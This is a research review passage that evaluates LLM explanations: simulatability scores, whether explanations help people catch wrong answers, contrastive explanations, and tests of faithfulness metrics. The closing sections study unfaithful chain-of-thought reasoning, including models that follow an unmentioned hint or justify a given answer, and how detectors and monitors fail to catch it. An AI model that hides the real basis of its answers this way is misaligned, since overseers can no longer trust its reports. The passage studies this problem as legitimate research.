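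Chains of thought had no such lead in the other studies. They did about as well as later explanations on StrategyQA and worse in Mayne and colleagues' tests of the Qwen 3 models. The Qwen 3 chains were more than five times as long as the explanations written for users, which may have made the relevant reasons harder to find. On SQuAD, though, a longer text is more likely to mention something that answers another question about the same passage.

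### Why good predictions are not proof of faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. This is reasonable, but an unfaithful explanation can also improve predictions.

One reason is that simulators use their own knowledge. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* is "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". A simulator that works out the answer itself will often predict a competent model correctly, regardless of the explanation. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations corrects for this, but not for cases where the explanation helps by supplying a fact about the task, as with the Office of Eastern Medicine.

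An explanation can also help by correcting a simulator's tendency to predict changes too often. When the target model kept its answer on the altered question, Mayne and colleagues' simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Any convincing defense of the original answer might make the simulator less likely to predict a change.

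To find out whether any plausible explanation would do, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Here are the resulting NSG scores for the leading models in each family:

| Target models | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
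| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and all the differences were statistically significant. The saleswoman's case shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised her low pay and junior job given her age and degree. In a version of the case where she had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

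So the explanations do contain something specific to the model. But another model's explanation achieved between 88% and 95% of the score, even though that model had no access to the target model's reasoning. Most of the gain must therefore come from information that a capable outsider could supply. Similarly, in the SQuAD study, Llama's chains of thought gave a gain of 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers. The difference of two to four points is therefore better evidence of how much the model reveals about itself, and a full NSG of 35% should not be read as a measure of that.

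Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, though a simpler account is also possible. If Claude generally associates low pay with people leaving their jobs, that association could shape both its answer and its explanation without Claude observing its own reasoning. The explanation would still be informative about Claude, but it might be wrong when Claude departed from its usual associations.

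An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still give the wrong cause. For example, a model might choose the cupboard whenever the word "dried" appears, but explain that it chose the cupboard because the plates are clean. In ordinary questions, dried plates are nearly always clean. If the two go together in 95 of 100 altered questions, a simulator that uses the false explanation will be right at least 95 times. Only unusual cases, such as plates with dried egg on them, can expose the error.

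Comparing the explanation with another model's does not solve this problem, because the false reason may be specific to the target model and still predict its answers better than the other model's reason does. Drawing the questions from real data makes the problem worse, since real records preserve the usual connections between features. Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time can break those connections, but it can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied it to the cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A tester who suspects a particular false cause needs a few edits that are unusual but possible, in addition to the natural ones.

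A low gain is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be unfaithful or the simulator may have been unable to use it. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful description of it, but no person could use them to predict an answer.

### What a foil adds to the prediction

Nearly all the evidence on new questions comes from tasks with two possible answers, where the foil is always the other answer. When there are more than two, a contrastive explanation implies a more specific prediction about the model's behaviour.

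The one-sided explanation "Clean, dry plates are stored in a cupboard" implies only that dirty plates may go somewhere else. A contrastive explanation adds "a dishwasher is for dirty ones", which implies where they will go. Suppose the target model answers ten questions about dirty plates with "dishwasher" six times and "oven" four times. A reader who predicts "not the cupboard" from the first explanation is right every time, while a reader who predicts "dishwasher" from the second is right only six times. The one-sided explanation scores higher because its prediction is less specific, and testing the contrastive one shows that the model does not always behave as the explanation implies.

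The baseline is still necessary, because most simulators would guess that dirty plates go in a dishwasher. One could adapt NSG to a single contrast by using only the altered questions that the target model answers with either the fact or the foil, and asking the simulator which of the two the model chose. If the model answers "cupboard" or "dishwasher" to 40 of 50 questions, and the simulator picks correctly 28 times without the explanation and 34 times with it, the contrastive NSG is (34 − 28) / (40 − 28) = 50%. The other ten answers need to be reported separately, as with Conti and colleagues' measure of coverage.

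For open questions, Chen and colleagues suggest showing the simulator the target model's real output among fake ones and asking it to pick the real one. A foil could serve as one of the fakes. The choice of fakes determines how informative the test is. If Sam's plates are greasy and the model answers "in the dishwasher", "in the cupboard" is a useful fake because the explanation gives a reason to reject it. If the fake were "in the bathtub", the simulator would pick the right answer without reading the explanation, so even a good explanation would produce no gain.

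## Measuring whether an explanation helps people judge an answer

A person who asks a model where Sam's clean plates go usually wants to know whether to believe the answer. An explanation helps if it makes them better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. This differs from simulatability, which is about predicting what the model will say. The explanation "The oven's heat keeps clean plates free of germs" would help a simulator predict the answer "oven", but a reader convinced by it would accept a wrong answer.

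### Why plain accuracy misleads

The share of answers that readers judge correctly can favor a reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. A reader who accepts every answer without reading any explanations makes 90 correct judgments. A second reader, who spots 6 of the 10 wrong answers but also rejects 7 right ones, makes only 89.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that corrects for this. They call the property it measures error verifiability, meaning how well an explanation enables a reader to tell whether the answer is correct. The test has two rounds, one in which the reader sees only the question and the answer, and one in which the explanation is there too. The verdicts from the first round sort the answers into four cells, and the score depends on how well the reader does in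 each cell in the second round. Here are invented figures for the second reader:

| Cell | Answers | Judged correctly with the explanation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, accepted when seen alone (FP) | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer, rejected when seen alone (TN) | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Right answer, rejected when seen alone (FN) | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Right answer, accepted when seen alone (TP) | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |

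The score is the plain average of the four rates:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

The second reader's score is (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4 ≈ 0.73. The reader who accepts everything is always wrong in the first two cells and always right in the other two, and so scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Rejecting everything or tossing a coin also gives 0.5.

An explanation that changes none of the reader's first verdicts gets 0.5 as well, because the reader stays wrong in the FP and FN cells and right in the other two. A score above 0.5 can be attributed entirely to the explanation only if readers would otherwise repeat their first verdicts. If a reader judges every answer twice without an explanation, is right 80% of the time in both rounds, and makes unrelated mistakes in each, the reader would correctly judge 80% of the answers in every cell in the second round, for a v_bal of 0.8.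 A tester therefore needs a control group that judges the answers a second time without explanations.

### How well model raters stand in for people

Human judgments are expensive, so Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To check these raters, they had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them.

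Agreement was highest when the models could reason in writing before judging an answer shown without an explanation (a kappa of 0.48) and when they judged an explained answer directly (0.50). Zhu and colleagues call the agreement high and used these two settings in their other experiments.

Much of this agreement would arise even if models and people reacted to explanations differently. With explanations, the students were right 81% of the time and the models 85%. Half of the answers in the sample were right, so if the two groups made mistakes on unrelated problems, kappa would still be about

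2 × (0.81 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.15) − 1 ≈ 0.43.

The observed 0.50 is only slightly higher. It is good evidence that both groups can judge mathematics but weak evidence that the same explanations mislead them.

The students' results also show why a control is needed. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. With roughly 150 judgments in each condition, the difference is within sampling error, so the explanations had no detectable effect. Because the sample was balanced across the cells, 80.9% is roughly equivalent to a v_bal of 0.81, which would look like a good score to anyone who did not know that the students did at least as well without explanations.

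### Better models, harder errors

Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models on five sets of questions. These are the results for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that the raters spotted with the explanation:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | v_bal | Spotted, if accepted when seen alone (%) | Spotted, if rejected when seen alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
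| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4 | 0.760 | 46.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 0.804 | 59.5 | 76.4 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 0.788 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7 | 0.627 | 7.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9 | 0.569 | 7.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2 | 0.640 | 22.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8 | 0.653 | 15.7 | 35.5 |

The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, and the difference came from their wrong answers. The raters did well on right answers from all seven models. But when they had already rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, reading the explanation led them to accept the answer about three times in four.

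Zhu and colleagues report the same trend on all five sets, but there is a clear exception. On MATH500, which contains competition-level problems, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest v_bal of all, 0.833.

The trend also does not prove that better models write more misleading explanations. A strong model fails mainly on hard questions, where errors are hard to spot whatever the explanation. Sorting answers by the first verdict corrects for difficulty only roughly, because it splits them into two groups. A model that is 98% accurate gets only about four of 200 questions wrong, and those four answers determine half of its score. Some of them might be mistakes in the answer key.

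Comparing one model at different stages of training avoids some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2 from training on example answers to preference optimization, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. On GSM8K, Tulu's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without an explanation, the share they spotted with one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations hide signs of error.

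The average score does not show how widespread this change was. Preference optimization raised v_bal in six of the eight reported combinations of model and question set. But in all eight, raters became worse at rejecting wrong answers that they had rejected when seen alone, and better at accepting right answers that they had doubted. The explanations made them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Anyone who uses v_bal should therefore publish the four rates with it.

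Restyling the explanations did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues rewrote them as numbered steps, in formal language or more briefly, and on GSM8K each version lowered the score for all three models. Making the least confident responses sound uncertain usually raised the score by less than 0.02, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong.

Two methods that added information worked better. In the first, a model compared the response with other responses to the same question and wrote any disagreements into the explanation. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics, but had no consistent effect on factual questions. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation had a note beside any that were false or impossible to verify. This raised v_bal on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

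The second method is essentially a fact-check inserted into an explanation, and raters still missed many errors. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, they accepted about half of Llama 3.1's wrong answers that had looked right to them when they saw only the answer. The first method is closer to contrastive explanation because it compares the answer with alternatives.

### Showing people both sides

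Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested a form of contrastive explanation on 80 crowd workers, split into five groups of 16 that received different kinds of help. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. GPT-3.5 generated the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages. For the one-sided version, it labelled the claim true or false and gave reasons. For the contrastive version, it generated one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false, shown side by side.

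Without help, the workers judged 59% of the claims correctly. The one-sided explanations raised this to 74% and the passages to 73%, though workers took about 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. The similar totals hide a large difference between claims on which the one-sided explanation gave the right verdict and those on which it gave the wrong one:

| Help | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
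|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Workers judged answers less accurately with a wrong one-sided explanation than with no help. Showing both sides prevented much of this harm but also reduced the benefit of right explanations, and both differences were statistically significant. The results for showing both sides were not significantly better than those for the passages in either column.

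Whether both sides are better overall depends on how often the one-sided explanation is wrong. Write *w* for that share. The expected accuracies are

one-sided: 0.87(1 − *w*) + 0.35*w*

both sides: 0.73(1 − *w*) + 0.56*w*.

The two accuracies are equal when 0.14(1 − *w*) = 0.21*w*, or *w* = 0.40. Showing both sides therefore makes people more accurate only if the one-sided explanations are wrong more than about 40% of the time. GPT-3.5's were wrong for 22% of the claims, which gives an accuracy of 0.76 with one-sided explanations and 0.69 with both sides. The break-even point is imprecise because each group had 16 people, and a rough 95% interval runs from 15% to 65%.

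If newer models make fewer errors, showing both sides becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. If one-sided explanations were wrong 5% of the time and human behavior stayed the same, showing both sides would lower accuracy by about 12 points.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, though, and believing a false verdict can be worse than doubting a true one. At GPT-3.5's error rate, showing both sides adds 0.14 × 0.78 ≈ 0.109 needless doubts per claim and prevents 0.21 × 0.22 ≈ 0.046 false beliefs. Showing both sides would be worthwhile if a false belief did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless doubt.

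According to their comments, the workers chose the explanation that seemed stronger in about 42% of cases, and in 27% both explanations supported the same answer. One true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The explanation of why this was false gave Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction, a mistake readers could see without knowing any astronomy.

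Readers could not detect other mistakes from the explanations alone. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The supporting explanation repeated that he was third, and the opposing one said he was fifth. Neither explanation included anything to settle which was right, though the passages could have settled it.

Like NILE's explanations, these pairs are only loosely contrastive, because each explanation just argues for its own verdict. The contrastive version also both adds an opposing argument and removes the model's verdict, so some of the drop in misplaced trust may have come from hiding the verdict.

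### When the answer stays visible

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed participants the model's answer in all five conditions. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The study recruited 25 high school graduates per condition, who could follow the subject but would struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

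One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a one-sided explanation, arguments for and against the answer, the reasoning trace that R1 wrote before answering, or a summary of that trace. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference (points) | False trust (%), with 95% interval |
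|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 (38.2–56.5) |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 (35.8–52.5) |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 (32.2–50.3) |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 (34.9–52.6) |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 (33.7–50.5) |

Palod and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that arguments for and against were the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was three points lower with these arguments than with one-sided explanations and one point lower than with reasoning traces, but each interval is about 17 points wide.

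The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers is a more direct measure of how well people tell them apart, and it was just as large for people who read the reasoning traces as for people who read arguments on both sides. Those who read arguments on both sides accepted fewer correct and fewer incorrect answers, so they were more cautious but showed no sign of being better at telling the two apart.

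The paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in the table, false trust is highest with no explanation.

Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. Overall accuracy with two-sided explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy with one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.46) or traces (*p* = 0.93). With two-sided explanations, participants were more accurate than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.017). But the researchers compared two-sided explanations with four other conditions on each of these outcomes, and neither result would be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to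 0.0125.

The second result is still worth following up because it agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that one-sided explanations lead people to accept errors. A larger study could settle whether the benefit is real when the answer stays visible.

False trust also depends heavily on how often the model is right. In this study half the answers were wrong, so a person who accepted everything would have a false trust of 50%. Suppose instead that the model is right 95% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. False trust would then be

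(0.05 × 0.580) / (0.05 × 0.580 + 0.95 × 0.740) ≈ 4.0%

with one-sided explanations and 3.5% with both sides. The two acceptance rates are easier to compare across studies because they do not change with the mix of answers.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their usefulness. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 72% for the two-sided explanation and 57% for the trace. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they did not find it helpful.

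In one example, the model evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as a sign error that would lead to option B. This is a useful hint about where option B comes from, but only a reader who can do the integral can rule the error out. The prompt asked for reasons against every answer, so correct answers got them too.

### Choosing a foil the reader would have picked

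Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts which alternative the reader has in mind. The explanations in the previous two studies did not have to address that alternative. Participants read a short description of a fictional person and chose the best of seven exercises for that person. In one case, Natalie is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The system recommended pilates and predicted that most people would choose resistance training. According to its explanation, resistance training may be better for muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

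The system works in four steps:

1. It represents how well exercise *y* suits person *x* as a list of numbers, *g*(*x*, *y*), covering intensity, goals and preferences. The recommended exercise is the one with the highest score *w*ₑᵀ*g*(*x*, *y*), where the weights *w*ₑ come from an exercise scientist's choices.
2. It scores the exercises again with weights learned from the choices of ordinary people. The highest-scoring exercise other than the recommended one becomes the foil.
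3. It multiplies each entry of *g* by the expert's weight for that entry and subtracts the foil's results from the recommendation's. Positive entries favor the recommendation, and negative ones favor the foil.
4. GPT-4 turns the entries that differ into a written explanation.

The third step directly applies Lipton's idea of a relevant difference. It omits Natalie's preference for indoor activities because both exercises satisfy it, whereas the one-sided explanation of pilates includes this preference.

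The experiment had 628 participants. They answered five questions without help, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more without help. The final five measured what they had learned, after adjusting for the first five:

| Help on the 14 questions | Share correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 0.43 |
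| Contrast with the predicted choice | 0.47 |

People learned more from explanations that contrasted the answer with their predicted choice than from one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.02), gaining 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The advantage over a random foil was marginal (*p* = 0.09), so the evidence that the choice of foil matters is at best suggestive. Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise still met some of the person's needs, so even the random foils were fairly sensible.

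Contrastive explanations did not help participants judge the recommendations. While receiving recommendations, participants chose correctly 56% of the time when the explanation contrasted the recommendation with a predicted foil and 58% of the time when it was one-sided. Both groups followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time.

The design made this result likely, because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the predicted foil was also wrong and usually less tempting. The explanation therefore compared two wrong choices and supported one of them. In Si and colleagues' study, by contrast, one of the two sides was always right.

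This points to a general limit on contrastive explanations. If *w* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and *h* is the share of those cases in which the foil is the right answer, an explanation can show the reader the right answer as an alternative in only *w* × *h* of all cases. With two options *h* is 1, and in Buçinca and colleagues' study it was 0. With five options and a random foil it is 1/4. For example, if a model wrongly chooses the oven for Sam's plates and the right answer is the cupboard, explaining why it did not choose the dishwasher will not bring the cupboard to the reader's attention.

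The best foil for teaching may therefore be a poor one for catching errors. A learner benefits from seeing why their likely mistake is wrong, while a person checking an answer benefits most from seeing the strongest alternative, which might be the model's second choice or another model's answer.

Participants who had to choose first, and then read why the system's choice was better, felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw the predicted foil in advance. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

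### Sources and contradictions

More argument helps readers little if they cannot check the claims in an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links to sources help. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They could consult a reply from an imaginary model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the reply was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three links.

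| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right (%) | Agreed when it was wrong (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

The last column gives right and wrong replies equal weight, so a person who always agreed with Theta would score 50%. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong replies. Sources increased agreement with right replies and reduced it with wrong ones, although participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Several participants said they changed their answer when the linked page contradicted Theta.

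The accuracies are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. People's own guesses leaned towards the wrong answers, so when Theta gave no explanation, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The sources were real pages with mostly accurate information. Invented or irrelevant links might have made wrong replies more credible without helping people spot the errors.

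An explanation can reduce the benefit readers get from evidence. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong replies from 68.2% to 76.9%. Si and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the Wikipedia passages. When the explanation was wrong, workers' accuracy was 0.54 with the passages alone and 0.43 with both, though that difference may be due to chance.

Participants relied less on wrong answers, however, when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said that the country holds more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so some of the difference could be due to the questions themselves.

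The comments that Si and colleagues collected support the finding. When workers reached the right verdict despite a wrong one-sided explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation labeled a claim about a man's death and burial false but included facts that confirmed it.

Readers can use this cue without knowing the subject, but a model trained to write more coherent explanations will produce fewer contradictions, even when its answers are wrong. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues' raters rejected fewer wrong answers after preference optimization.

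## Testing the faithfulness metrics themselves

Researchers cannot check a faithfulness score against a known answer, as they can with a reader's verdict on an answer, because nobody can observe a model's true reasons. When two metrics give opposite results for an explanation, comparing them does not show which is right. To test a metric, researchers need cases where they already know the model's reason, usually because they planted it.

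### Editing a fact to create a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava developed such a test, causal diagnosticity, in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edit facts in a model so that its answer stays the same but the reason for it changes. One question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, because the grape and the kiwifruit are fruits. They then edit the model so that it classifies the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture. The answer is still two, but the reason should now be that the countertop and the kiwifruit are fruits.

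For the edited model, "A countertop and a kiwifruit are fruits" is faithful but false, while "A grape and a kiwifruit are fruits" is true but unfaithful. A metric that really measures correctness will therefore give the higher score to the wrong explanation. The test counts how often a metric gets such pairs right:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs).

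A metric that scores explanations at random gets about 0.5.

The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. Four of the metrics measure how altering a chain of thought changes the answer's probability. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. It appears twice, once for explanations given before the answer and once for those given after it. The averages below are over each metric's eight published scores.

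| Metric | What it does | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols | 0.73 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Early answering | cuts the reasoning short | 0.65 | 0.44–0.86 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | compares input contributions | 0.56 | 0.35–0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | compares input contributions | 0.55 | 0.32–0.94 |
| Adding mistakes | inserts an error into the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.40–0.64 |
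| Simulatability | tests whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.50 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer | 0.48 | 0.39–0.56 |

Only the filler tokens metric performs significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Most of the other metrics would be a poor basis for choosing between two explanations.

CC-SHAP's extreme scores all come from the analogies, where it did very well with Gemma and badly with Qwen. These scores are hard to interpret because many of the edits apparently failed. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. The edited models nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. If an edit fails, the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are wrong, and even a good metric can get a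 low score. Without the analogies, the average for filler tokens is 0.74 and both CC-SHAP averages are close to 0.53.

A successful edit does not guarantee that the labels are correct either. The model might have the altered facts and still answer "two" because two is a common answer to such questions, in which case neither explanation would be faithful.

### Why graded scores did better

Zaman and Srivastava also compared two versions of each metric that alters the reasoning. The binary version records only whether the answer changes, and the continuous version records how much its probability changes. With Qwen on the fact-checking task, using the continuous version instead of the binary one raised diagnosticity from 0.500 to 0.828 for filler tokens and from 0.496 to 0.756 for early answering. Paraphrasing was the exception, and its continuous version did slightly or moderately worse on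 three of the four tasks.

The likely reason is that both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so altering either one often leaves the answer unchanged. For example, removing a faithful explanation might lower the probability of "cupboard" from 0.90 to 0.55, while removing an unfaithful one might lower it only to 0.85. "Cupboard" remains the top answer both times, so a binary metric gives the two explanations the same score, while a continuous metric records drops of 0.35 and 0.05. Ties could also explain why simulatability, which was scored as yes or no here, stayed close to 0.5. Siegel and colleagues had raised the same objection to the original insertion test.

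The drawback of continuous scores is that they also respond to damage unrelated to the explanation's reasons. Early answering kept the first third of an explanation's characters, so the text often broke off mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava cut the explanations at more natural points, the difference between Qwen's and Gemma's results narrowed on three of the four tasks. Some of the original drop in probability probably came from the broken sentences.

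Causal diagnosticity cannot evaluate the insertion tests of Atanasova and colleagues, because those tests require the model to write a new explanation for each altered input, while causal diagnosticity uses explanations supplied by the researchers. It also needs a score for each explanation, which the correlational counterfactual test does not provide. So the metrics that best suit explanations written after the answer have not passed this kind of check, and the two that were checked, CC-SHAP and simulatability, scored near chance.

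The approach could be adapted to contrastive explanations, although the pairs in the study vary the reason for the answer and leave out the reason against a foil. An edit could replace the fact that dishwashers are for dirty plates with the claim that they only hold cutlery. The model should still answer "cupboard" for Sam's clean plates, but reject the dishwasher for a different reason. A suitable metric should then score "a dishwasher only holds cutlery" above "a dishwasher is for dirty ones", even though the first is false.

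### Reasoning that people have labelled

Edited models are artificial, so other researchers have collected ordinary reasoning and had people label it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) provides chains of thought with expert labels and uses them to compare eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning, including altering the text, using the model's probabilities and asking an LLM judge. Unfaithful reasoning was harder to detect on questions that need specialist knowledge and with more advanced models.

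These labels are weaker evidence than a successful edit. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading applies here too. Annotators can notice a conclusion that contradicts the steps before it, but they probably won't notice when the model wrote a neat derivation to fit an answer it already had.

A third option is to use tasks whose output reveals the intermediate steps. For example, if every route to a puzzle's solution ended in a different code, the code would show which route the model took, and a researcher could compare it with the route in the explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) tested metrics against known answers of this kind. In their study, metrics that alter the text did worse than chance, according to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026).

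### Detection fails where answers are wrong

Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the *FaithCoT-Bench* labels and separated right answers from wrong ones. The 1,303 fully labelled chains come from four models and cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and difficult biology questions:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

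About 69% of the unfaithful chains have wrong answers, so a detector could do fairly well by finding wrong answers without measuring faithfulness.

The researchers compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. The next table gives the results for 633 chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which saw the question, the options and the full response but not the answer key. Step removal deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful chain.

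| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| LLM judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Angdembay and colleagues found that knowing only whether the answer was wrong worked as well as or better than every metric they tested. The judge did better, but its advantage was much smaller on wrong answers. None of the other metrics was detectably above chance on wrong answers, including one that checked whether each step follows from earlier ones. The intervals were wide, so small effects remain possible. This is a problem for developers looking for faults, because wrong answers most need explaining.

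It may partly reflect how people labelled the chains. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, which could have made them more suspicious of the reasoning. Until July 2026, the documentation for the released data also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two columns.

Step removal gave a stranger result. On right answers, it usually gave the faithful chain the lower score. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem itself can work out a deleted step again, so the deletion has little effect, whereas a chain written to justify a given answer may need all its steps. On this account, step removal measures how much the answer depends on the written text.

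Such dependence is still relevant to faithfulness. If a model gives the same answer without a step, that step may not have been necessary, even if it seemed sensible to the annotator. The metric may have measured whether the model needed the text, while the annotators may have judged whether the text was an honest derivation. That could also help explain why filler tokens did well in causal diagnosticity while step removal failed here. Zaman and Srivastava compared two explanations of the same answer, whereas the *FaithCoT-Bench* comparison mixes questions that differ in how easily a model can solve them without help.

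### Unfaithful reasoning made to order

Angdembay and colleagues also tried to produce unfaithful chains without relying on annotators. They took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint pointing to the right answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They kept a chain if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For comparison, they used chains from problems the model had solved unaided.

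Step removal failed again, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. This makes annotator error a less likely explanation, but the labels have other problems. When the researchers asked the same problems once more without the hint, 59% of the new answers were right, so many of the switches might have happened anyway. The faithful chains also came from easier problems, where a model can more easily replace a missing step.

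An even simpler way to obtain unfaithful reasoning is to give the model an answer and tell it to write a justification. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such chains from the model's hidden states. It beat chance for all seven models they tested but failed on the labelled chains, where its average AUROC across layers was 0.43 for Llama's wrong answers. A classifier trained on the chains with hints reached 0.62 on the same labelled chains, but the equivalent classifier for Qwen did no better than chance.

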